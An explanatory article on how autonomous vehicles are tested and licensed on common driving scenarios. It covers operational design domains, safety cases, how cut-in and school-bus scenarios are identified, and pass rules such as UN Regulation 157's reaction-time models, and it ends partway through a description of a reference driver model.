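# Testing and licensing autonomous vehicles and other AI systems on common scenarios before deployment

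## What a test before deployment is meant to show

An autonomous vehicle drives itself, for all or part of a trip, without a human watching the road. Some already carry the public as taxis. The company Waymo had opened its service in ten US cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese company Baidu runs a similar service in Wuhan and elsewhere. Before such a vehicle drives with nobody at the wheel, its maker tests it on everyday situations, such as a pedestrian stepping onto a crossing or a school bus stopped with its lights flashing. In many places, a regulator then asks for evidence of how it performed.

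In one common scenario, a driverless taxi is travelling at 30 miles an hour on a city street when a car from the next lane pulls in ahead of it, a bit too close and too slow. Most human drivers handle this routinely by easing off and braking if they have to. The taxi's software has to detect the movement, predict where the other car will end up, and brake early enough to miss it, but not so hard that a van behind hits the taxi.

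A regulator would want to see the taxi slow in time when a car cuts in front of it, and to know how small the gap can be before the taxi fails to do so. The regulator would also want to know whether the result changes at dusk, or when a motorcycle cuts in instead of a car. If the company showed the manoeuvre on a test track with a dummy car, the regulator would ask whether the taxi would do the same on a real street, and whether the fleet will still be running the same software next spring as the version that passed in the autumn.

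### The system, its limits and the permissions it needs

The regulator is judging the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving while the system is switched on. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, defines driving to include steering, accelerating, braking, signalling, watching the road and working out how to respond to whatever turns up. The definition excludes choosing the destination.

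The term "automated driving system" (ADS) excludes driver assistance that a human must supervise. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard from which California takes its vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The most important distinction for testing is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver must monitor the road throughout and be ready to take over at any moment, as the car industry's guide, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, explains. From level 3 up, the ADS performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, so the British standards body's *Automated driving system (ADS)* (BSI, 2022) limits the term to levels 3 to 5. At level 3, a person must be available to take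 over when the system prompts them. A driverless taxi is level 4 and needs no such person within its operating limits.

If a level 2 car fails to react when another car cuts in, the human driver is supposed to catch the mistake. A driverless taxi has nobody to do this, so its tests have to show that the automated driving system (ADS) can handle the situation alone. At least in California, putting an employee in the driver's seat during trials does not make the taxi a level 2 car, because the classification depends on what the system is designed to do.

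An ADS's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed to drive in, including roads, speeds, weather and times of day. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested an open-source ADS called Autoware.Universe and defined its ODD as typical US city streets with a 30 mph limit, in the daytime, in sunny or cloudy weather. A test for that ODD can leave out cases such as a car cutting in on a wet motorway at midnight. It still has to cover the edge of the ODD, because a driverless taxi that reaches that edge, or suffers a fault, has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash.

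News reports often confuse road-test permits with deployment approvals. A road-test permit lets a company try a vehicle that is still in development on public roads, while a deployment approval lets it sell the vehicle or carry the public in it as a business. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as operation on public roads outside an authorised testing programme. California issues separate testing permits for vehicles with and without a test driver, so a vehicle with an empty driver's seat may still be in testing. A Californian test vehicle may also carry members of the public, as long as they pay no fee and the manufacturer receives no compensation for the ride.

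To move from testing to deployment, a company has to provide evidence, and regulators increasingly want it in the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under rules adopted in April 2026, California asks makers of light vehicles for a safety case and 50,000 miles of testing at each stage, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The safety case has to show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, which is a less strict standard than no risk at all. Besides driving tests, it covers cybersecurity, maintenance, the training of remote staff and how the company investigates incidents, so the taxi's response to a car cutting in would be only a small part of the evidence.

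### Working parts, crash protection and behaviour

People who ask whether a driverless taxi is safe may be asking any of three questions, and a good answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another.

A test before deployment may be meant to show that the vehicle's parts work, for example that the radar returns a signal, the brakes respond, and the computer keeps running if one of its processors fails. Engineers call this functional safety, and the international standard ISO 26262 deals with it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers equipment that works as designed but is not good enough for its job, such as a camera system that cannot pick out a grey car against a grey road.

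They may be asking what happens to people when the taxi crashes. This is called crashworthiness, and it is the main focus of the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) and similar rating schemes whose results carmakers advertise. These schemes also test some crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, but only one at a time in staged trials.

Or they may be asking whether the taxi behaves sensibly in traffic, which is the subject here. Liu and colleagues call this behavioural safety, and define it as the absence of unreasonable risk from a vehicle's unsafe responses to, and interaction with, the traffic around it. Even if every part of the taxi works and it detects the car cutting in, it can still brake too late or swerve into a cyclist. It can also brake so hard that the vehicle behind hits it, a crash that would be missed if the test tracked only the car in front. The definition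 also covers the minutes before the cut-in. Lingering in another driver's blind spot makes a cut-in more likely, so good behaviour includes avoiding that position.

In the 2025 trials, Autoware crashed several times in simulated roundabouts even though nothing was broken. It had the right of way, and when other drivers pushed in aggressively, it did not slow down until they had entered its path. The software was arguably allowed to keep going each time, and neither a brake test nor a crash rating would have revealed the problem.

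The boundary between inadequate function and bad behaviour is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Liu and colleagues define behavioural safety for a vehicle whose systems are otherwise working as they should, but they also treat the vehicle as a black box, so that an outside tester needs no access to its code. Such a tester can see the taxi hit the car but cannot tell whether the taxi failed to detect the car or detected it and responded badly. In another example, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection on a green light and blocked the traffic behind it, because the module that predicts other vehicles' paths did not account for traffic lights and predicted that a car facing a red light would drive straight through. One engineer might call this inadequate function and another might call it bad behaviour. A behavioural test catches the problem in either case, which is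 an advantage of the method, but diagnosing it requires access to the software.

Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90 per cent of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. A vehicle that handled only unusual situations well would therefore still crash, which is reason enough to begin testing with common scenarios such as the cut-in. The figure does not show that ordinary conditions are as dangerous per mile as unusual ones, because most driving is ordinary and most crashes would happen in ordinary conditions even if unusual ones were much more dangerous.

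### From a sample of situations to the street

Testers cannot stage every way another car might cut in front of an autonomous vehicle. Every test before deployment therefore relies on the inference that if a system behaves well in a sample of situations, it will also behave well in use.

An examiner watches a human learner for perhaps half an hour and infers that they can drive safely for the next fifty years. People hardly notice this inference, which works tolerably well because the examiner already knows a great deal about people, including that somebody who stops for one pedestrian will recognise the next one in a different coat. The blog post *A driver test for self driving cars* (2016) adds that the road test is only half of what a licence requires. The other half is a minimum age of 16, which the law uses as a rough stand-in for the judgement to notice when something is wrong and improvise.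 Software has no equivalent age, so the post proposes the rigour of the engineering process as the nearest substitute. A safety case now documents roughly the same thing.

Sivak, a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, argued in 2015 that young drivers get better at handling one situation by practising others, but self-driving vehicles do not. A vehicle either has the hardware and software for a given situation or does not, according to Sivak, and experience elsewhere does not change that. Sivak concluded that a restricted licence would suit a vehicle whose maker had ruled out conditions such as night driving and snow. This comes close to what an operational design domain (ODD) now does.

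That all-or-nothing picture is too simple even for a single kind of situation, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the car that cuts in holds a steady speed. If the taxi is a distance *d* behind it and closing at a speed *v*, the gentlest constant braking that avoids a collision, leaving out reaction time, is

*a* = *v*² / 2*d*

At a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the required deceleration is 1.25 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. Doubling the closing speed raises it to 5 m/s², which is hard braking. A taxi that never braked harder than 3 m/s² would pass the first test and hit the car in the second, though both are cut-ins with the same gap. Autoware braked this weakly in one of the simulated crashes, when a car turned left across its path. It began to brake within a second but peaked at about 3 m/s² when it needed more than 4.3.

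The cut-in results were just as uneven. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware on 46 cut-in cases with different gaps and speeds. They ran each case three times, because neither Autoware nor the test equipment behaves identically on every run, and counted a case as failed if any run ended in a collision. Autoware passed 32 cases and failed 14. A tester who happened to choose only from the 32 would have reported that Autoware handles cut-ins.

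Testers can run only some cases, so any conclusion about the rest depends on an assumption. In the 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that a vehicle that passes at one combination of gap and speed will very probably pass at combinations close to it. The harder the case, the closer those combinations must be. From this they argue that passing enough well-spaced cases shows, at a stated level of confidence, that the vehicle has the skill being tested. According to the 2016 post, however, an acceptance test can at most prove a system unsafe, if something goes wrong during the test.

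The two positions are closer than they sound. The stated confidence depends on the assumption about neighbouring cases, and in their worked cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. If that is about right, the passes provide a lot of information. If the software has abrupt gaps in its abilities, they provide much less, even though the test score would be the same.

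For the whole inference to go through, from a set of passed cases to good behaviour across the ODD, four things must hold.

1. The sample represents use. The cut-ins in the test resemble the ones on the taxi's streets in their gaps, speeds and types of vehicle, and the other situations the taxi will meet there have their place in the test too.
2. The pass rule captures sensible behaviour. "No collision" is the simplest rule, and a taxi could satisfy it while terrifying everyone nearby.
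3. The test setting matches the road. What the taxi does in a simulator, or in front of a dummy car on a track, it would also do in front of a real car with a real driver.
4. The software deployed is the software tested.

Regulators have started to write parts of this into law. A United Nations vehicle forum approved the first global rules for ADS in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, makers must show that their test environments are credible and that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment, which is sensible because the inference from test results may sometimes fail. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but they will take longer in the countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The formal notice sent on 30 July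 (United Nations, 2026) gives those countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot bind any of them before the end of January 2027.

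## What a scenario is and how the common ones are found

Before testers can stage a cut-in for a driverless taxi, they have to describe it precisely enough that someone else could reproduce it. "A car pulls in ahead" is too vague because it covers both a car drifting across 40 metres in front and a car swerving into a 5-metre gap. Testers also have to decide that cut-ins belong in the test ahead of the thousands of other things that happen on roads.

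### Scenes, manoeuvres, scenarios and test cases

The French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility (DGITM) has published a series of working papers on driving scenarios. Its *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022) defines a scene as a description of the vehicle and its surroundings at one moment, including the road, the people and objects on it, and conditions such as weather. A scenario is a sequence of scenes and needs at least an initial scene, an event or action, and a final scene. An event is a change in the vehicle's surroundings, and an action is a change in the vehicle.

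In the initial scene of a cut-in, the taxi is driving at 30 mph in the right-hand lane of a dry road at noon, and a slower car is a little ahead in the left-hand lane. The event is the car crossing the lane line, and the taxi's braking is an action. In the final scene, both vehicles are in the right-hand lane, moving at the same speed and some metres apart.

A manoeuvre is one road user's action, such as changing lanes, and the same manoeuvre occurs in scenarios that require very different responses from the taxi. A car cuts in when it changes lanes into the taxi's path. If the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary motorcycle, engineers call it a cut-out, and the taxi may have much less time to react.

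A behavioural competency is a skill, such as responding to vehicles that cut in, and testers need many scenarios to test it. A scenario becomes a test case when testers fix every quantity in it and add a rule for passing, for example that the taxi touches nothing and does not brake so hard that the van behind hits it.

### The cut-in in words, ranges and numbers

Testers describe scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario uses only words. A logical scenario turns the words into quantities and gives each a range, and a concrete scenario takes one value from every range. A cut-in might look like this:

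| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a city street with two lanes each way, a slower car moves from the next lane into the gap ahead of the taxi. |
| Logical | Taxi's speed 10 to 13.4 m/s; gap when the car crosses the line 5 to 30 m; closing speed 0 to 10 m/s; car's sideways speed 0.5 to 2 m/s; the car then holds its speed, accelerates or brakes. |
| Concrete | Taxi's speed 13.4 m/s (30 mph); gap 10 m; closing speed 5 m/s; sideways speed 1 m/s; the car then holds its speed. |

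Engineers often reduce the gap *d* and the closing speed *v* to a single number, the time to collision. This is how long the taxi would take to hit the car if neither changed speed:

*T* = *d* / *v*

The concrete cut-in in the table has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The measure is handy, but it hides how hard the taxi has to brake. Since *d* = *vT*, the gentlest braking that avoids a crash, *v*²/2*d*, comes to

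*a* = *v* / 2*T*

When the time to collision is one second, a car with a closing speed of 10 m/s must brake hard, at 5 m/s², to avoid a crash, while a car with a closing speed of 2 m/s needs only gentle braking, at 1 m/s².

A carelessly written rule can leave this gap. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) reproduces an earlier French list that calls for a range of cut-ins, including at least one with a time to collision under a second. A designer could meet that minimum with a car that cuts in slowly just under 2 metres ahead, travelling only 2 m/s slower than the taxi. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, which DGITM also reproduces, are stricter. They require different distances, relative speeds and times to collision, with both cars and motorcycles cutting in at different sideways speeds and then accelerating, braking or holding their speed. Some of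 the cut-ins must be so severe that the vehicle cannot avoid a collision.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

Six gaps and six closing speeds make 36 concrete cut-ins. With three sideways speeds, three things the vehicle might do once it is in the lane, and a choice of car or motorcycle, there are 648. Adding three kinds of weather (dry, wet and foggy) and three times of day (day, dusk and night) brings the count to 5,832. If the road can run straight or bend either way, the count triples to 17,496.

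Considering a third road user multiplies the total by four, to 69,984 combinations, because there may be nobody else nearby, a van close behind, a car alongside, or a cyclist at the kerb. At five minutes a run, a test track operating day and night would need 243 days to stage each combination once.

DGITM multiplies options in this way to get a minimum of 896 scenarios for plain lane keeping, with no other road user doing anything dangerous. It combines seven road layouts, four kinds of roadside, and two options each for the surface, bends, slopes, a vehicle in the next lane and visibility. The minimum for turning left at a junction is 5,760 scenarios, and the total for all the ordinary manoeuvres on the list is about 20,000.

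DGITM then adds dangerous behaviour by others. It lists about 30 hazards for a vehicle keeping its lane, such as a pedestrian who stops halfway across the road. Together with the road and visibility options, these produce more than 13,000 combinations.

Functional scenarios are few enough for people to discuss. DGITM fits the EU's detailed scenarios into a table of 60 rows, four of which cover cut-ins, including one for a pedestrian or cyclist who moves into the vehicle's path. DGITM also recommends an order for building such tables. If the danger is a collision with another road user, designers should first combine the two parties' actions, then vary the road and the weather. If the location requires caution, as a bus stop with people waiting does, they should start with the location, because the vehicle should slow down whatever each person there does next.

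Neither the grid nor the table shows which scenarios a vehicle will meet often. Engineers look for them in crash records, in recordings of ordinary driving, in the operational design domain (ODD), and in experts' analysis of what could go wrong.

### Crash records

Analysts who work from crash records take a large set of police reports and group the crashes by what each vehicle was doing just beforehand, instead of by the damage. Crashes in which a car ran into stopped traffic form one group, and those in which a car hit another while changing lanes form a different one. These groups make up a pre-crash typology, and counting the crashes in each group ranks them by frequency.

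The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) produced an analysis of this kind in 2007. According to DGITM, it became the basis for about 50 functional scenarios that NHTSA published in 2018 for testing automated vehicles. *Mcity ABC Test* (Peng, 2019), a driving test proposal from the University of Michigan's vehicle research centre, drew on a later NHTSA ranking of collisions between vehicles. Three everyday manoeuvres (following another car, changing lanes and turning left) matched seven of the ranking's ten priority situations, which is a good reason to test them first. The French scenarios from crash data include less obvious situations, such as a parked driver opening a door into the lane, and a cyclist riding legally against the traffic.

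Crash records show where human drivers fail, so they miss even common situations if people handle them well. Peng gives human error as a contributing factor in 94 per cent of fatal US crashes, and some human errors, such as falling asleep, have no equivalent in software. Software also fails in ways that human drivers rarely do. Autoware, for example, stopped in the middle of an intersection on a green light, and tests drawn from a typology of human crashes would probably not cover this.

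Police reports also seldom give the gap or the closing speed, so they can supply a functional scenario but not the ranges for a logical one.

### Recordings of ordinary driving

Recordings of everyday driving can supply those ranges. Researchers fit sensors to cars that people use for their normal journeys, and software searches the recordings for a pattern. To find cut-ins, it might look for a vehicle from the next lane crossing the line ahead, and note the gap and the speeds each time. With enough miles, the researchers can tell how often cut-ins happen, which gaps are usual and which are extreme. Peng reports that the University of Michigan has collected tens of millions of miles of such data over 20 years.

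Recordings also capture near-misses, which rarely appear in police records. SHRP2, a large US collection, contains 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. These figures come from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, which summarized a paper that the European Commission submitted to the UN's vehicle forum.

The Commission's paper also covers how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving, which matters to anyone searching millions of miles automatically. If one crash and one stretch of normal driving were picked at random, the crash would be rated the riskier of the two about 88 per cent of the time using the distance to the vehicle ahead, and about 83 per cent of the time using time to collision. A search that relied on either measure would miss some dangerous moments and flag many harmless ones.

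How common a situation appears depends heavily on where the cars recorded it. Peng cites a 2018 General Motors safety report in which the frequency per mile of situations such as left turns and lanes blocked by roadworks could differ by a factor of 40 between San Francisco and Phoenix. A ranking from one city could therefore mislead a company starting service in the other. Even tens of millions of miles of recorded driving will contain very few fatal crashes. The recorded drivers were also dealing with other humans, and they might cut in more boldly on a driverless taxi that they expect to brake.

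### Working from the operational design domain

Engineers can derive scenarios from the ODD without any traffic data. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, points out that the types of scenario a vehicle may encounter depend on its ODD. A low-speed city shuttle has to deal with pedestrians and cyclists, while a system for dry, divided motorways mostly has to deal with other vehicles.

The EU's rules contain principles for the derivation, which in practice comes down to a few steps.

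1. Describe the ODD. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard also known as ISO 34503, provides a common vocabulary for this, covering lanes, junctions, temporary structures, weather, lighting and other traffic.
2. List who and what can appear there, from cars, buses and motorcycles to pedestrians, cyclists, animals and debris.
3. List what each of them can do. The vehicle ahead can slow down, stop or change lanes, and a pedestrian can cross at a marked crossing or away from one.
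4. Identify the competencies that these events call for, such as yielding to the pedestrian or adjusting to the lane change. The ordinary versions are the nominal scenarios.
5. Push the nominal scenarios to extremes, with smaller gaps or worse visibility, to get critical scenarios. Then add failures of the vehicle's own equipment.

The UN forum wrote a similar method into the rules it approved in June 2026. A January 2026 draft of the relevant annex, in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, is titled "ODD-based Behavioural Competencies and Scenario Identification Approach". By May, the first table in Annex 5 covered animal behaviour as specifically as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

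At that May session, the group Sentient Futures proposed that the rules' definition of "other road user" also include animals. Some experts wondered whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting left the question for July. The definition matters because a derivation can only produce scenarios from the actors and events listed in the tables.

The method also can't establish how often a situation occurs. It can show that a pedestrian may cross away from a marked crossing in a given ODD, but not whether this happens hourly or once a year. AVSC, an industry consortium that publishes guidance on competencies, treats them as a starting point for further assessment, which seems about right.

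### Expert hazard analysis

Experts can also start with what could go wrong. The regulation on automated lane keeping from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum, requires manufacturers to do this. They must work down from possible hazards to the design, and up from the design to possible hazards. The regulation names three techniques and allows similar ones.

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers go through the system part by part and work out what would happen if each one failed. For example, if a side sensor loses track of motorcycles at close range, the taxi will detect some cut-ins late.

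A fault tree starts from a crash and works backwards through the combinations of causes that could produce it. For example, if a taxi hit a car because it braked too late, the tree might trace the late braking to low sun blinding a camera while spray interfered with another sensor.

In system-theoretic process analysis, analysts go through the commands within the system and work out when it would be dangerous to give, withhold or mistime each one. For example, when another vehicle cuts in, it is dangerous to brake too late, or to brake too sharply with a van close behind.

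All three can identify a situation that has not yet caused a crash and show why it is dangerous. A group of people with different jobs can do something similar less formally. In September 2024, DGITM brought together officials from the transport and interior ministries and specialists from technical organisations to think up functional scenarios. Their lists included scenarios missing from the existing ones.

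Experts can only guess at how often a scenario occurs, though, and they may all overlook the same thing. DGITM accepts that it is hard to show that a list based on expert opinion is representative, especially of the most severe situations. The EU therefore draws on data as well as expertise in its rules, and expects incident reports to provide new scenarios once vehicles are in service.

### The lists that people have drawn up

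Mcity's list shows how practical limits affect which scenarios are chosen. Peng's colleagues and the centre's industry partners reviewed several published sets, including Waymo's and those of three Chinese cities, and compiled 50 scenarios in 2019. Half involve mainly the car and the road, such as following lane lines or driving through a tunnel. Another 18 involve other vehicles, and the remaining seven mostly concern pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, animals and people directing traffic. From these, Mcity selected 35 that corresponded to major crashes and could be run on its own test track.

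Mcity dropped 15 scenarios, including driving over a bridge, starting on a steep hill, and responding to animals. It also dropped motorcyclists but kept golf carts. Motorcycles would almost certainly rank above golf carts in US crashes, so the remaining 35 scenarios are better understood as common dangers that one track could stage than as the most common dangers on the road. For low-speed shuttles that follow a set path, Mcity used the ODD to cut the list again, to 16.

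Most of Mcity's entries are competencies rather than scenarios. For example, "Detect and respond to school buses" describes a skill but doesn't specify whether the bus is ahead or oncoming, what its lights are doing, or whether a child is in the road.

The lists from the 2024 French seminar are closer to scenarios. There are more than 200 entries, some of them duplicates, in seven families:

- manoeuvres that driving examiners commonly assess
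- situations that are frequent in crash data
- conflicts at junctions
- encounters with pedestrians and cyclists away from junctions
- secondary crashes, where the response to one road user endangers another
- places that call for caution even though no collision is imminent
- courtesy, which includes slowing down at a puddle to avoid splashing people on the pavement

These lists have no regulatory force. DGITM credits the much shorter set of about ten "essential" scenarios to work by the EU and the UN. The EU's 2022 version covers lane changes, turns, turns across traffic, and a vehicle ahead braking as hard as it can. It also covers road users weaving while moving in the same direction, pedestrians who may step out, motorway entries and exits, toll stations, and pedestrians in the path of a self-parking car. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended the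 rules that contain this set.

A list of ten items cannot represent everything that happens on a road, and DGITM does not want regulators to treat it as if it could. If a regulator accepted a fixed list as proof of safety, it would take on the responsibility for choosing the right scenarios, which the law places on the maker. DGITM would use a list to check the maker's own work. If the maker has not considered a family of scenarios that is on the list and within the vehicle's ODD, the regulator has reason to suspect that the maker has not thought through the foreseeable situations.

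DGITM would also let the maker identify the most severe scenarios in each family, reasoning that a vehicle that copes with those will cope with milder ones. This reasoning is the weakest part of the proposal. Peng accepts it for crash protection, where damage rises with speed, but argues that automated vehicles can respond in many ways to the combined effects of their sensors, software and computing load. A vehicle might therefore pass a severe scenario and fail a milder one.

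Longer collections are kept as databases. The University of Warwick runs one in the UK called Safety Pool, and Germany's PEGASUS project developed its own method of generating scenarios. The University of York's *Defining operating scenarios* describes OpenSCENARIO, a standard for encoding scenarios so that different organisations can share them. Japan's SAKURA project aims to set numerical limits on what counts as reasonably foreseeable. For a cut-in, that would mean using data to find the gaps and speeds beyond which a manufacturer need not plan.

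### Common by what measure

"Common" can mean that drivers meet a scenario often, that it accounts for many crashes, or that it accounts for many deaths. The invented figures below, for human drivers in one US city over one year, illustrate how much these three measures can differ.

| Scenario | Encounters | Crashes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 10,000,000 | 800 | 2 |
| The car ahead brakes hard | 2,000,000 | 4,000 | 4 |
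| A school bus is stopped with its lights flashing | 500,000 | 5 | 1 |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crossing in the dark | 100,000 | 200 | 20 |

A tester with time for only one scenario would choose a different one depending on whether the ranking was by encounters, crashes or deaths. The cut-in makes up 79 per cent of the encounters in the table but only 7 per cent of the deaths. Hard braking by the car ahead accounts for the most crashes. The pedestrian in the dark makes up less than 1 per cent of the encounters and 74 per cent of the deaths.

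The rankings come apart because deaths are the product of three quantities:

deaths = encounters × crashes per encounter × deaths per crash

For the pedestrian, this is 100,000 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 20. For the cut-in, it is 10,000,000 × 0.00008 × 0.0025 = 2.

The number of encounters with a scenario depends mainly on the place and the traffic, crashes per encounter depend on the driver, and deaths per crash depend largely on speed and on whom the vehicle hits. When software replaces the human driver, crashes per encounter can rise or fall, so a ranking of scenarios by human crashes or deaths may no longer hold. A ranking by exposure (the number of encounters) carries over better, as long as the vehicle drives in the same places at the same times, but it would have testers spend most of their time on situations in which hardly anybody dies.

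A sensible list therefore uses more than one measure. It includes scenarios in which many people die, as well as scenarios that come up often, because even a small weakness in the software would show up repeatedly in those.

### The stopped school bus

The school bus ranks last in the invented table by both crashes and deaths. In the US, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing, and the rule often applies to traffic in both directions. Someone who commutes along a bus route may meet one every school day. Nearly everyone knows the rule and children seldom get hurt, so crash records show little reason to test the scenario.

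That low count reflects how human drivers behave. In the table, they crash once in every 100,000 encounters. If an automated driving system (ADS) drove round the bus as if it were an ordinary obstacle and crashed once in every 5,000 encounters, the same 500,000 encounters would produce 100 crashes instead of five.

Other ways of finding scenarios can also miss the stopped school bus. Recordings will include it only if the cars were out on school days at the right hours, so a fleet that gathers data only at night will never record one. The EU's table for deriving scenarios groups buses with other vehicles, and one of the events it lists is the vehicle ahead coming to a stop. If engineers go no further than that, they will treat a stopped school bus like any other stopped vehicle. A driver may normally pass a stopped vehicle when the way is clear, but should not pass this school bus.

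DGITM's approach could leave the bus out for a different reason. When DGITM draws scenarios from driving exams, it sets aside yes-or-no rules, such as stopping at a stop sign, to concentrate on matters of judgement, such as merging from a side road. Stopping for a bus's flashing red lights could be classed as a yes-or-no rule, even though the driver may also have to decide what to do when the lights are still amber or the bus is on the far side of a divided road. The closest entry in the seven French families is overtaking public transport while passengers get on or off, which assumes that overtaking is allowed.

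The school bus is an obvious scenario to people who know American roads, and it is on Mcity's lists of 50 and 35 scenarios. The list of 16 for low-speed shuttles omits it, so an operator using that list would have to check whether school buses ever stop on the shuttle's route. Including a scenario on a published list only ensures that somebody has thought of it. Years after Mcity published its lists, Waymo had to recall its software because of how its taxis behaved around stopped school buses.

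## What counts as sensible driving

Liu and colleagues failed Autoware on a cut-in if any run ended in a collision. A regulator could choose a different pass rule, which could change the result of the same run. Suppose a car pulls in so close in front of a driverless taxi that no human driver could avoid hitting it, and the taxi brakes so quickly that it only nudges the car's bumper. The taxi would fail under Liu and colleagues' rule, even though it drove better than a person could.

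Regulators and makers have five main rules to choose from, and they often combine them:

- No collision: the vehicle passes if it touches nobody and nothing.
- No avoidable collision: the vehicle fails only if it has a collision that a competent and careful driver in the same position would have avoided.
- Obedience to traffic law: the vehicle passes if it breaks no rule of the road, such as a speed limit or a duty to give way.
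- Safe distances: the vehicle passes if it keeps at least the gap that a formula gives for its speed.
- A lower crash rate: a fleet passes if it crashes less often per mile than human drivers do on comparable roads.

A ban on all collisions is easy to check, but it is too strict for a severe cut-in by another vehicle and too lenient towards a taxi that avoids contact by stopping dead in traffic. The draft of the UN's global rules was softer, requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", as quoted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. Under that wording, people can dispute who caused a crash.

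Safe distances are just as easy to check, and the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains a formula for them. The regulation covers automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. For speeds up to 60 km/h, the minimum gap to the vehicle ahead rises from 1 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. A taxi doing 30 mph would need a gap of about 20 metres. If another car cuts in 12 metres ahead, the taxi is in breach through no fault of its own, so the regulation lets the system restore the gap at the next opportunity, without braking harshly unless there is an emergency. The formula is therefore useful for judging ordinary following but of little use in the seconds when a crash is likely.

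Traffic law is an incomplete standard for sensible driving, because a driver can obey every rule and still hit somebody. A crash rate counts crashes whatever their cause, but it only becomes reliable over a great many miles, so a licensing test can't measure it. A fleet could also crash less often than the human average, which includes drunk and tired drivers, and still fail repeatedly in one particular situation.

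The remaining standard is the competent and careful human driver, which several laws use as their minimum. Regulation 157 defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than in "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Anyone applying this standard to a cut-in has to decide how quickly such a driver reacts.

### How reaction time decides which crashes are avoidable

The braking formula given earlier, *v*²/2*d*, left out reaction time. If the taxi's driver, human or software, takes a time *t* to start braking, the gap *d* shrinks by *vt* in the meantime, where *v* is the closing speed. The taxi then has to lose all of that speed within the remaining distance, *d* − *vt*. Putting this distance in place of *d* gives the gentlest braking that avoids a crash:

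*a* = *v*² / 2(*d* − *vt*)

For a closing speed of 8 m/s and a gap of 12 metres, this gives:

| Reaction time | Gap left when braking starts | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 0.35 s | 9.2 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| 0.75 s | 6 m | 5.3 m/s² |
| 1 s | 4 m | 8.0 m/s² |
| 1.15 s | 2.8 m | 11.4 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | none | the taxi hits the car before it brakes |

If the taxi reacted instantly, its passengers would feel it brake firmly. If it reacts three-quarters of a second later, it needs to brake twice as hard. If the taxi can brake at no more than 7.6 m/s², only a driver who reacts within 0.97 seconds can avoid the crash.

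If the taxi hits the car, whether it passes depends on how quickly the regulator's imaginary driver reacts. If that driver reacts in 0.9 seconds, the crash counts as avoidable and the taxi fails, but if the driver takes 1.1 seconds, the same crash counts as unavoidable and the taxi passes.

Regulation 157 has a binding rule for cut-ins that is the same equation rearranged. Dividing the distances by *v* turns them into a time to collision, *T*, and the system must avoid a crash whenever

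*T* > *v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35

When another car cuts in, the regulation assumes braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, the system therefore has to avoid a collision whenever the gap is above about 8.1 metres. The delay is shorter than most human reaction times, but it is counted only from the moment the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the line, and changing that starting point can matter as much as changing the delay. The rule applies only if the car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the tyre reached that position.

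### The two model drivers in Regulation 157

Regulation 157 also contains two reference driver models, which are formulas for how an attentive human would react to cut-ins, cut-outs and sudden braking by the car ahead. A tester simulates a scenario with one of the models controlling the car. If the simulated car avoids a crash, the scenario counts as preventable and the ADS should avoid the crash too. Otherwise the scenario counts as unpreventable, although the regulation notes that an ADS may avoid some crashes that a human could not.

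In "Performance model 1", the driver reacts after a fixed delay. Another car's movement within its lane counts as normal wandering until the car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of the lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. The brakes take 0.6 seconds to reach full deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²).

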